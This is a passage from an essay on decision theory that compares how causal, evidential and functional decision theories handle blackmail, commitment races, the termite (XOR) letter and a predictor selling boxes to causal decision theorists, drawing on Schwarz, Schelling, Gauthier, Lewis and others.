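Retro Blackmail raises a more theoretical difficulty. Yudkowsky objected beneath the essay that a CDT agent who makes a grand commitment becomes a son of CDT, not an FDT agent. A CDT agent judges the commitment by its effects, so it can value the commitment only against predictions the commitment could influence. Schmied replies in a footnote that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been modelling people's earlier selves closely enough. A predictor would need a model detailed enough to distinguish someone who was going to make the commitment from someone who was going to adopt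 FDT, and the two are very similar.

That seems right for models as detailed as source code, but a blackmailer can rely on the past in cruder ways. Suppose she chooses her victims from a list of people who paid someone else two years ago. Someone on the list who has since committed to refusing will still get a letter, and will suffer the full damage by refusing. An FDT agent would pay in this case, since the list doesn't depend on the agent's present reasoning. An agent with the standing commitment would also pay, but only if the commitment's terms exclude forecasts of this kind, and Schmied leaves the exact terms to later research. Schmied's reply also helps little with software, since anyone can keep a perfect copy of an old version.

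### Does a good commitment make refusing rational?

Causal decision theorists can welcome almost everything in Schmied's proposal, because Schmied concedes their main point. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, says it is uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to one box before the prediction should do so. But he describes this as turning her later self into an automaton, which only executes a plan and doesn't decide anything when it takes the box. A rational agent may therefore end up taking one box, though she can't rationally *decide* to take it. By the same reasoning, a victim who has bound herself refuses to pay without deciding to refuse, so her refusal is no evidence that an unbound victim should refuse.

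The victim who left a deposit with her lawyer still decides whether to pay when the letter comes. She rationally refuses, because paying would now also cost her the deposit, a loss that an unbound victim doesn't face.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it must also be rational to behave predictably as though one had committed to it, since the act is what matters. But the difference matters to a causal decision theorist, because making the commitment causes the blackmailer to expect refusal, whereas refusing after the letter has arrived does not. The argument is weaker still in Retro Blackmail, because CDT doesn't recommend making the commitment there in the first place.

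Schwarz also doubts that people should commit in advance to a way of handling a whole class of problems that may never come up. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take two boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. He sees no reason to think that this demon is more or less likely than the original one, so we can't say which disposition pays better without knowing more about the world.

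A commenter on the post replied that situations like Newcomb's problem are common, because people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that such examples may seem convincing because they oversimplify what people want. People also care about integrity, their reputation and punishing unfair offers, and those who do can have good reasons to keep their word without any new decision theory.

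The reader's reply is somewhat persuasive for blackmail. Blackmailers have an obvious motive to look for agents who would pay, and it is harder to see who would reward such agents. But a business partner whom the same secret would ruin might well prefer to work with someone who would pay.

The dispute about commitment is older than FDT. Philosophers call an agent resolute if she carries out a plan even when she would now prefer to drop it. Bermúdez (2010) argues that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective, but the agent would have to act on it from another. Under blackmail, refusing looks best to someone viewing the whole arrangement from outside, but the agent has to choose after receiving the letter, when paying looks better.

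Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments on the other side. According to some, it can be rational not to reopen a settled question, so a victim who had decided to refuse could reasonably ignore the comparison between $1,000 and $1,000,000. Others are based on assessing ways of deliberating instead of single acts. If a way of deliberating is beneficial overall, it may be rational to act on it even when it goes against one's present preferences.

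Arguments for keeping to a plan help only an agent that has made one, and in Retro Blackmail a CDT agent never has a reason to plan to refuse.

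## Blackmail between people who cannot predict each other reliably

An ordinary blackmailer can often guess what her victim will do by working out which choice would be least bad for him, even though he has no source code for her to read. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, describes this kind of guess more exactly.

### Donald and Stormy

Schwarz gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money, he can pay, or he can expose her as a blackmailer, which also makes his indiscretion public. Schwarz gives no figures, so suppose that she would demand $10,000, and that exposure would cost Donald $100,000 and Stormy $40,000. The game then looks like this:

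- Stormy makes no threat. Neither gains or loses anything.
- Stormy threatens Donald.
  - Donald pays. He loses $10,000 and she gains $10,000.
  - Donald exposes her. He loses $100,000 and she loses $40,000.

We can solve the game by starting from the last move. Once Stormy has threatened him, Donald loses $10,000 if he pays and $100,000 if he refuses, so he pays. Stormy foresees this, so she threatens him, since she gains $10,000 if she does and nothing if she doesn't.

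A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own. This game has two equilibria. In the first, Donald would pay if threatened, so Stormy threatens him. In the second, Donald would expose her, so she leaves him alone. His plan does him no harm in the second equilibrium because he never has to carry it out. But if Stormy did threaten him, he would do better to drop it.

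Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out plans like this. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, meaning the part of the game that remains after a given move, even if play never gets there. Only the equilibrium in which Donald pays meets this condition. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965, according to Econlib's biography of him.

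Donald reasons about the threat as a CDT agent reasons about the letter. He takes the threat as given and picks the available act that loses him the least, which makes threatening him worthwhile. Stormy doesn't need to be a good predictor. She comes out ahead on average if he is more than 80% likely to pay, and knowing his losses may be enough to make her that confident.

According to Schwarz, FDT tells Donald to expose Stormy, but that holds only if her guess depends on how Donald himself reasons. If she assumes that everybody takes the least damaging way out, he is in the same position as the dentists in the earlier example, and FDT tells him to pay.

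### When the blackmailer can back down

Donald's refusal exposes them both at once. In many blackmail cases, though, the victim only says no, and the blackmailer then has to decide whether to carry out her threat. Suppose that after a refusal Stormy can either publish the secret, with the same losses as before, or keep quiet and lose nothing.

Stormy now moves last. Publishing would cost her $40,000 and gain her nothing, so she keeps quiet. Donald foresees this and refuses to pay, so Stormy gains nothing by threatening him. If making a threat carries even a slight risk, she doesn't make one. A CDT agent would therefore refuse this kind of blackmail without needing a new decision theory.

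Daniel Ellsberg discussed the problem from the blackmailer's side in a 1959 lecture, which the research organisation RAND reprinted. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that threats are usually implausible because they would be costly to carry out. He lists four ways to make one believable:

- The blackmailer can bind herself irrevocably.
- She can put up a forfeit that she loses if she backs down.
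- She can make the victim unsure what it would be rational for her to do.
- She can seem irrational, or actually be irrational.

The unstoppable program is an example of the first. It removes the blackmailer's temptation to back down after a refusal and leaves the victim with the last move.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compares this tactic to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". When two drivers are heading for a collision, one may lose the ability to prevent it before the other does. If the first is going too fast to stop and the second knows it, the second has to give way.

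### Refusing to protect a reputation

A CDT agent has a reason to refuse a blackmailer if refusing now will cause fewer threats later. Suppose that twenty blackmailers approach Donald one after another, and each knows how he treated the previous ones. Each has a different secret, so exposing one leaves the others still usable as threats. Paying all twenty would cost Donald $200,000. If he refused the first and that secret came out, he would lose $100,000, but if his refusal deterred the other nineteen, he would still save $100,000 compared with paying everyone.

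But if we solve this game backwards, Donald pays every blackmailer. He will pay the twentieth because there is nobody left to deter. Everyone knows this, so exposing the nineteenth wouldn't deter the twentieth, and he should pay the nineteenth too. The same argument applies to the eighteenth and so on back to the first.

This is Selten's chain-store paradox. In the version in *Reputation and Repeated Games* (Rasmussen 2006), a chain has shops in twenty markets, and in each one a rival decides whether to enter. The chain can fight the rival, at a cost to both, or share the market. One would expect it to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest, but reasoning backwards from the last market implies that it never fights. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), Selten found this conflict between game theory and plausible behaviour "disturbing", and thought that explaining how people really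 act would require a theory of limited rationality.

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposes that a player should instead treat such a game as an individual decision problem, assigning a probability to every later choice, including other people's, and then working backwards. Exposing the first blackmailer costs Donald $90,000 more than paying. If he would otherwise have to pay the rest, exposing the first is worthwhile when he expects it to deter more than nine of them. This is an ordinary CDT calculation, and it differs from Selten's argument only in that Donald isn't certain how everyone else will reason.

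Rasmussen thinks the most successful answer is to suppose that the players don't know everything about each other. Blackmailers might think there is a small chance that Donald is the sort of man who always refuses. If he pays once, they will know he isn't, but if he refuses, they will think it more likely that he is. So even if Donald would rather pay, he has a reason to refuse early in a long series of threats. The early blackmailers may realise that he could be bluffing, but this doesn't help them, because he will refuse either way. If he is bluffing, he will start paying near the end of the series, when he has too little left to protect.

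The backward argument also fails if there is no last blackmailer. Suppose that after each encounter there is a fixed chance of another. Donald can refuse everyone because he expects that paying once would bring threats from all the later blackmailers. Since exposure costs ten times as much as the demand, refusing is worthwhile if he would otherwise expect to make more than ten payments, including this one. This requires the chance of another encounter to be above 90%.

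That doesn't mean he *will* refuse. Almost any pattern of behaviour can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in an endlessly repeated game if the players care enough about the future (a result known as the folk theorem). Paying every time is an equilibrium too. Which equilibrium Donald ends up in depends on what the blackmailers expect of him.

Schelling says that people can stake their reputations on standing firm only if others will learn both what they first said and what they finally did. Hush money is secret, so a victim who pays may keep his reputation for refusing. If other blackmailers realise this, that reputation is worth less to him.

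### Pride and vengefulness

Donald may also refuse under CDT if he is proud, like the victim Schwarz described earlier, and giving in would feel worse to him than losing $90,000. In that case, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which he would expose Stormy if she blackmailed him, and she leaves him alone.

Schwarz uses this possibility to answer an argument from evolution. He grants that situations like Donald's have arisen often in human history, and that people who refused might have done better. But natural selection could have led people to refuse by making them proud, vengeful or concerned for others, without changing how they reason about causes. He recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for fuller accounts.

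It is fair to object that this changes Donald's problem instead of solving it. A Donald who cares only about money still pays, and he can't become proud by deciding to once the threat has arrived. But Schwarz's claim is about which agents would do well in a world like ours, and those agents can care about more than money. A proud Donald also has an advantage over an FDT agent with purely financial goals if Stormy misjudges them and makes the threat anyway. He prefers exposing her to paying, whereas the FDT agent must expose her even though paying would be better by the agent's own values.

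Pride protects him only if Stormy can detect it. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. People can fake a vengeful temper, but Schelling says that seeming vengeful is easiest for those who really are.

If Stormy can't tell who is proud, other people's pride can matter as much as Donald's own. She needs more than 80% of her victims to pay for blackmail to be profitable, so she gives it up if more than a fifth of them are proud, which also protects the victims who would have paid. If only a tenth are proud, she makes an average of $5,000 per victim and keeps blackmailing people, and each proud victim loses $100,000 when he exposes her.

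### Commitments that others can see

A victim without pride can still arrange a penalty for paying, like the deposit with the lawyer described earlier. In Schelling's example, a man wants to buy a house worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. If he can show the seller the bet in time, she must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling concludes that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself.

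Schelling points out that the seller can undo such a commitment by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Suppose Donald has promised a friend $95,000 if he ever pays a blackmailer. The friend gets nothing as long as Donald refuses, so if Stormy offers the friend $1,000 to release him, the friend gains by accepting. Donald can then pay her without owing the $95,000. Making the same promise to many people would help, because Stormy would have to find and persuade all of them.

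Schelling also describes defences that involve no penalty. Someone who expects a threat can sometimes insure against it, so that it no longer frightens him, or make himself impossible to reach, like a customer who is never at home when a racketeer comes to sell him protection. But these defences must be in place before the threatener commits himself. After that, Schelling writes, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town". A CDT agent would agree, since refusing to read a letter doesn't stop a program that is already running.

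### Is it rational to carry out a costly plan?

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that an agent could carry out a plan without needing penalties for abandoning it. In his view, if it was rational to adopt the plan, it can also be rational to carry it out, even when dropping it would now be better.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, begins with two farmers. The first needs help with his harvest next week, and the second will need help a week later. The first is about to retire to Florida, so he gains nothing by returning help he has already received. The second can tell whether a promise is sincere. If the first judges each act only by its consequences, he knows he won't return the help, so he can't sincerely promise to, and he harvests alone. Gauthier concludes that this is the wrong way to deliberate, and that a way of deliberating should be judged by the options it opens up,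 such as making a sincere promise, as well as by the acts it leads to.

However, Gauthier adds the condition that carrying out the plan must leave the agent better off than if he had never adopted it. The farmer who returns the help meets this condition, because he is still better off than if he had harvested alone. Someone whose threat has failed usually doesn't meet it, because he would have been better off never making the threat, and carrying it out adds to his losses. Gauthier had argued in 1984 that it could be rational to carry out a failed threat, but he withdrew that claim in the later paper.

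Donald's plan to expose Stormy is itself a threat, meant to stop her from making hers. If she threatens him anyway, exposing her will cost him $100,000, whereas without the plan he would have lost $10,000. Therefore, he should pay by Gauthier's later standard.

But Gauthier allows for policies that cover many threats. If Donald's policy of exposing blackmailers has deterred ten others, each of whom would have taken $10,000, then without it he would have lost $110,000, including Stormy's demand. Exposing her costs $100,000, so he still comes out ahead, and exposing her is rational. Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could ever save. His later standard therefore seems to support Schwarz's view of the victim who must choose between ruin and a single payment of $1.

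David Lewis had rejected the 1984 view that same year, in *Devil's bargains and the real world*. He writes that forming an intention and acting on it are separate acts, and that one can be rational and the other irrational. Gauthier thought it inconsistent to approve of a policy while rejecting the acts it requires, but Lewis sees no inconsistency in judging two different things differently. Donald may be right to form a real intention to expose Stormy if forming it would deter her, and wrong to expose her if she isn't deterred.

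Lewis also considers how someone could give himself such an intention. The person would have to give himself a desire to act on it, and the act would then be rational in the minimal sense of satisfying that desire, though not in terms of everything else he wants. MacIntosh (2022) goes further and argues that if forming an intention would advance someone's aims, it can be rational for him first to revise those aims so that carrying out the intention would serve them too. MacIntosh thinks only a theory of this kind can consistently treat both promises and threats as rational. On such a theory, it would be rational for Donald to acquire the pride that Schwarz describes, provided he does so before Stormy makes up her mind.

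### Blackmailers who ignore predictions

A policy of refusing to pay protects people only if blackmailers avoid those who refuse. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that blackmailers could respond by never considering whether the victim will pay. If victims knew that blackmailers did this, refusing would no longer protect anyone.

The letter rates *a* and *b* would then be equal, so an FDT agent would pay, just as a CDT agent does.

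It may seem that Stormy should therefore threaten everyone. But this depends on how Donald would react to her policy:

| | Donald would pay | Donald would expose her |
|---|---|---|
| Stormy threatens everyone | She gains $10,000, he loses $10,000 | She loses $40,000, he loses $100,000 |
| Stormy threatens only people who would pay | She gains $10,000, he loses $10,000 | Neither gains or loses anything |

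If Donald's policy is already fixed, the blackmailer never gains anything by threatening everyone, and she loses $40,000 if he would expose her. Threatening everyone helps her only if he learns of her policy and decides to pay because of it.

FDT's recommendation to Donald then depends on why Stormy ignores predictions. If she is simply reckless, his reasoning had no influence on her and he should pay. But if she adopted her policy because she foresaw that he would pay anyone who had it, his willingness to pay led her to adopt it, and FDT recommends refusing. She could try to get around this by committing to her policy before she thinks about him. He could also commit before thinking about her, and then neither would be responding to the other.

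### The race to commit first

Schelling illustrates a simple form of this contest by imagining a culture in which anyone who says "cross my heart" is absolutely bound by their word. When two people bargain there, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. If they bargain by letter, however, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. They are then committed to incompatible terms, and there is no sale. Someone known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, since nothing the other side writes can deter her from making a commitment.

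Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences will tend to get into commitment races. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they will give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat, so each wants to commit first. Who counts as first depends on who learns of whose commitment before choosing, which may differ from who commits earlier in time. An agent who can predict another's commitment years in advance may already have to adapt to it.

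Agents in this race also gain by committing before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early to punish bullies, but with slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Years later they meet, each considers the other's demands unfair, and their commitments force them into a war that neither wanted. People also disagree about what counts as bullying. One commenter on the LessWrong post mentions firefighters' strikes, in which the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public.

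Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo's post that sensible agents wouldn't simply give in to whoever committed first. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. If he thinks $5 is fair and the other player insists on $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other player then averages slightly less than $5, so she gains nothing by insisting on more, and they still reach a deal most of the time.

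Under the same method, Donald would pay Stormy 79% of the time. She would lose $500 on average by threatening him, so she would leave him alone if she knew his policy. If she threatened him anyway, he would lose $28,900 on average, far less than the $100,000 he would lose by always exposing her. But paying would cost him only $10,000, so a CDT agent who already faced the threat would pay every time. Stormy would also still threaten him if she were committed to ignoring his policy.

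Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory, and didn't know how to generalize Yudkowsky's treatment of one game. Yudkowsky agreed that he had described only some properties a solution should have. Kokotajlo suspects that no simple decision theory will handle these situations well. But he expects capable agents to manage them at least as well as people do, using norms of fairness and a built-in resistance to exploitation.

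Agents might also agree to a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, so that they could withdraw ones that clash. This would prevent some disasters, though each agent might then wait for the others to withdraw first.

Another LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an artificial superintelligence could escape the problem by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The post now claims only that its method could prevent a disaster if both sides race and their commitments conflict only slightly.

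## A letter about termites that causal decision theory ignores

A CDT agent pays a blackmailer because she treats everything that happened before her choice as fixed. Soares and Fallenstein also devised a case in which treating the past as fixed protects her, while an EDT agent pays and gains nothing.

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She drafts a letter saying that she has sent it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

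- The house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the homeowner won't pay.

She then predicts what the homeowner would do on reading the letter, and follows the rule it describes.

People usually call this case XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor isn't threatening anyone, because she didn't put the termites there, can't remove them, and won't do anything to a homeowner who refuses.

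### Who gets the letter

If the predictor never errs, each combination of letter and termites can happen to only one kind of homeowner:

| Letter | Termites | Can happen to | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A refuser | $1,000,000 |
| Yes | No | A payer | $1,000 |
| No | Yes | A payer | $1,000,000 |
| No | No | A refuser | $0 |

Payers and refusers are equally likely to have termites, but a payer gets the letter when her house is sound, and a refuser gets it when her house is infested.

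An EDT agent who has the letter looks only at the top two rows. There, paying goes with having no termites and losing $1,000, while refusing goes with having termites and losing $1,000,000, so she pays.

After reading the letter, a CDT agent assigns some probability *p* to having termites. Her act can't change *p*, so she expects to lose *p* × $1,000,000 if she refuses and $1,000 more if she pays. She therefore refuses whatever *p* is, even if she knows that she follows CDT and can infer from the letter that she certainly has termites.

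An FDT agent also refuses, but she considers all four rows. Let *t* be the chance of termites before any letter comes. If her procedure outputs "pay" on receiving the letter, she expects to lose *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she expects to lose only *t* × $1,000,000. Her procedure affects whether the letter comes, but not whether she has termites.

CDT and FDT agents disagree about what would have happened if a refuser who has the letter, and therefore has termites, had paid. A CDT agent will say that the letter would still have come, the house would still have been infested, and she would have been $1,000 poorer. An FDT agent will say that the letter wouldn't have come.

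In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an anonymous correspondent suggests that never paying is the best strategy at the start, but that paying is best for someone who already has the letter. Soares answers that paying has no effect on termites at any stage, so it just wastes $1,000, and a causal decision theorist would say the same. Soares then adds FDT's reason, that the homeowner is choosing between the payer's two rows and the refuser's two rows. By choosing the payer's rows, she spends $1,000 to make sure the letter comes only when she has no termites.

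### What payers lose

Soares and Fallenstein call their earlier version Evidential Blackmail. It has a trading agent and an honest researcher like those in the virus case. The agent has heard rumours about the head of a company it has invested in, and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, then uses the termite predictor's rule to decide whether to write to the agent and ask for $100 million.

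| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | No message, loses $150 million | Message, pays $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuser | Message, loses $150 million | No message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

Before the message arrives, the agent's expected loss from the possible scandal is $0.6 million. An agent that follows EDT will still pay $100 million when the message comes, because it compares that sum with a certain loss of $150 million. The researcher can expect to collect from such an agent 99.6% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any competent predictor who knows that someone follows EDT can reliably take her money with cleverly worded good news.

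The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. In MIRI's exchange, Soares says that the termite case works at 99% accuracy, and probably even at 51% if termites cost enough compared with the payment. Suppose the homeowner thought termites were 50% likely before the letter. With a predictor who is right 51% of the time, termites are 49% likely given the letter and payment, and 51% likely given the letter and refusal. That two-point difference changes the expected loss from $1,000,000 of damage by $20,000, so an EDT agent pays the $1,000.

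The scandal version needs a much better predictor because scandals are so rare. If the researcher were right 99% of the time, most messages to agents that refuse to pay would be mistakes. An agent that received the message and refused would face about a 28% chance of a scandal, or an expected loss of $43 million, so even an EDT agent would refuse to pay $100 million. It would pay only if the researcher's accuracy were above about 99.8%.

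Being a refuser is better at any level of predictor accuracy, unlike with an ordinary blackmail letter, because a refuser who gets the termite letter by mistake loses nothing.

### A threat and a piece of news

The house either has termites or doesn't before the predictor makes any forecast, so her forecast affects only whether she sends the homeowner a letter. In the program case, by contrast, being a payer causes the danger that the victim then pays to avoid.

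| | Blackmail letter from a perfect predictor | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast decides | Whether there is a threat | Whether the news arrives |
| CDT | Pays | Refuses |
| EDT | Pays | Pays |
| FDT | Refuses | Refuses |

A CDT agent follows the same rule in both cases, holding the running program fixed in one and the termites fixed in the other. This works well with termites because they depend on neither her choice nor her disposition, whereas the program does depend on her disposition. So her refusal here doesn't show that she generally resists people who exploit predictions.

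Refusers may gain from the termite letter, because it warns them that they have termites and costs them nothing. A refuser who knows about the predictor can also infer from the absence of a letter that her house is free of termites. A payer could learn just as much by the opposite inference, but she pays $1,000 whenever her house has no termites. The predictor earns nothing by warning refusers, though doing so may help convince payers that her letters are true.

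### Is paying for good news irrational?

The simplest defence of EDT is to compare the people who receive the letter. Suppose there are 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, and a tenth of each group have termites. The letter goes to 900 payers, who lose $1,000 each, and to 100 refusers, who lose $1,000,000 each. An EDT agent with the letter can argue that she is in one of these two groups and would much rather be in the first.

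Causal decision theorists made a similar comparison about the blackmail letter. But a blackmail victim who pays prevents the damage, while the 900 payers here would have had sound houses anyway. If we include everyone, payers lose $100.9 million and refusers lose $100 million. The difference is the 900 payments.

Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory in a short book of that name, recommends considering what one's decisions reveal instead of what they cause. By that standard, the homeowner should pay, because paying reveals that her house is sound. But it is hard to find any other standard that favours paying. In the termite case, refusing costs less on average, and it also saves $1,000 for any given letter and house. These two tests gave opposite results in Schwarz's case of $1 or ruin.

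Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think the best evidence against EDT comes from cases like this, where it gives plainly bad advice and its rivals don't. The title refers to David Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Lewis based the charge on Newcomb's problem, which Isaacs and Levinstein consider a poor example because FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory also take one box, for reasons that have nothing to do with managing the news. They think the termite case supports Lewis's charge but prefer their own example, which doesn't need an exotic predictor.

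In their example, kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John (heads) or torture him (tails). They then show him a light in each of two rounds. It is 90% likely to be green if the coin landed heads, and 90% likely to be red if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory after each choice, and he is certain that he always chooses the same way.

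If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the red light might be one he paid for earlier, so it is weaker evidence of tails. In a version with exact figures, Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that the chance of torture is then about 87%. EDT therefore tells him to pay, though paying doesn't affect the coin and payers are tortured just as often as everyone else. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that predicts your migraines to add some false alarms, so that each warning is less alarming.

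According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed answers the charge by saying that "ostrich-like" can mean several things. Ahmed reserves the term for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example with a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend such pills. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pills, but still think John's payment shows that EDT is flawed.

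Ahmed seems right that the comparison with an ostrich is imperfect. An ostrich that hides its head is still in danger, whereas the EDT agent who pays the termite predictor correctly believes that her house is sound. Her mistake was to spend $1,000 for nothing.

### Can an EDT agent avoid paying?

Other defenders of EDT try to show that, properly applied, it doesn't recommend paying in such cases. The best-known attempt is the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence". In the smoking lesion problem, someone who notices that she wants to smoke already has evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so she may as well smoke.

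Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this doesn't help with the termite letter, because an EDT agent pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. The letter connects termites to her action, not to an urge she could notice beforehand. She will refuse only if she is already certain that she won't pay, because then she can't evaluate paying. They cite James Joyce's objection that a theory of rational choice can't be correct if it works reliably only when someone else has identified the best act and convinced the agent that she will choose it.

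An EDT agent could also protect herself in advance. Before any message comes, the trading agent would value a binding commitment to refuse at $99.6 million. *Naturalized induction*, an Alignment Forum post that rejects many criticisms of EDT, says that EDT recommends immediately modifying oneself to choose without updating on observations. EDT has an advantage over CDT in Retro Blackmail, because an EDT agent would treat its own decision to become a refuser as evidence that the old copy would decide the same. But this defence means that the agent must stop following ordinary EDT before the letter comes, and an agent who hasn't done so will pay.

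A commenter on *Anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem*, a LessWrong post, offers a more general excuse. The commenter calls blackmail a kind of violent attack, and says that followers of any decision theory would do badly if attackers singled them out. This excuse doesn't fit the termite letter, because the predictor harms nobody and applies the same rule to everyone, and any homeowner who predictably refuses to pay can keep her $1,000. It would be a good reply if the predictor punished people for following EDT.

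Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, has a more promising idea, similar to Neal's idea about Newcomb's problem. An agent reading the message might be the predictor's simulation, which has to read the message whether or not there is a scandal, so the message is weaker evidence than it seemed. Treutlein says this makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless".

Whether this is enough depends on how the agent assigns probabilities when it doesn't know which copy it is. Suppose the simulation also cares about the real agent's money. The agent might decide that it learns nothing from reading the message, since at least one copy was bound to read it. The chance of a scandal then stays at 0.4% whatever the agent does. It expects to lose $100.2 million by paying and $0.6 million by refusing, so it refuses.

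Alternatively, it might give double weight to possibilities in which both copies read the message. In the scandal case it still refuses, because a scandal remains less than 1% likely either way. But suppose a homeowner who reasons this way initially thought termites were 50% likely. Both copies read the letter if she would pay and has no termites, or if she would refuse and has them. With the double weighting, termites are one third likely if she pays and two thirds likely if she refuses. Her expected loss is about $334,000 if she pays and $667,000 if she refuses, so she pays. She also pays if the predictor can forecast her choice without running a simulation that she might mistake for herself.

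## Two boxes sold to a causal decision theorist at a loss

A causal decision theorist who pays a blackmailer can blame her circumstances. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2019), a short philosophical play, takes this excuse to an extreme. Professor Causey works in a building whose electrical outlets scan the brains of people who approach. If the scan shows that he is likely to touch an outlet, the outlet shocks him when he touches it, and would shock him slightly harder from a distance if he didn't. He touches every outlet and always gets a shock, while people who never touch them walk past unharmed. In a footnote, Elga notes that CDT's defenders can say that every outcome typically available to Causey involves a shock, so choosing the milder one is no embarrassment.

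*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a buyer who can't use this excuse, because nobody threatens him and he can refuse to buy and keep all his money. Under CDT, he should still make a purchase that loses money on average.

They think this kind of loss is also harder to dismiss as far-fetched. Someone might keep to CDT because she doesn't expect to meet Newcomb's predictor, but people who can make money from CDT agents have a reason to look for them.

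### What a box is worth

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and he has no coin or other random device that she can't predict.

| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
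|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| He buys nothing | $3 | $3 |

Whichever box the buyer chooses, the seller thinks there is a 25% chance that it holds $3. She receives $1 and expects to give away 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so she makes an average profit of $0.25 per sale.

A buyer who follows CDT treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the probabilities he gives to the three predictions, in the order of the table. For him, the chance that a box is full is:

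- Box 1: *p*₂ + *p*₀
- Box 2: *p*₁ + *p*₀

The three probabilities sum to one, so these two chances add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least one. At least one box therefore has a 50% or greater chance of being full. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 to him, which is $0.50 more than its price, so he buys it.

Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is worth only $0.75, because buying it is evidence that she predicted he would, which makes it 75% likely to be empty. He could have foreseen this change of mind, but CDT values the box using the beliefs he held before taking his own choice into account.

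An EDT buyer values each box by what he should expect if he buys it, so he declines. An FDT buyer also declines, provided the prediction depends on his decision procedure. A causal decision theorist can object that declining wastes an opportunity. If the buyer declines and the seller's errors are split evenly between the boxes, each box is 87.5% likely to be full, so he is turning down a $1 box with an expected value of about $2.63.

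The seller doesn't need to be right 75% of the time. A CDT buyer always takes one of the boxes, so she would be right half the time by guessing. Suppose she is right with probability 1/2 + *e*, and the prize is *X* instead of $3:

- The buyer is sure to buy if *X* / 2 is more than $1, so *X* must be above $2.
- The seller profits if (1/2 − *e*) × *X* is less than $1, so *X* must be below $2 / (1 − 2*e*).

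A prize can fall between these limits whenever *e* is above zero. At 75% accuracy, the prize can be anything between $2 and $4. At 51%, the upper limit is about $2.04, and the seller would earn about one cent per sale with a prize of $2.02.

### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday

So far the buyer loses only on average, and CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a version in which he is certain to lose. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will accept, and he cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

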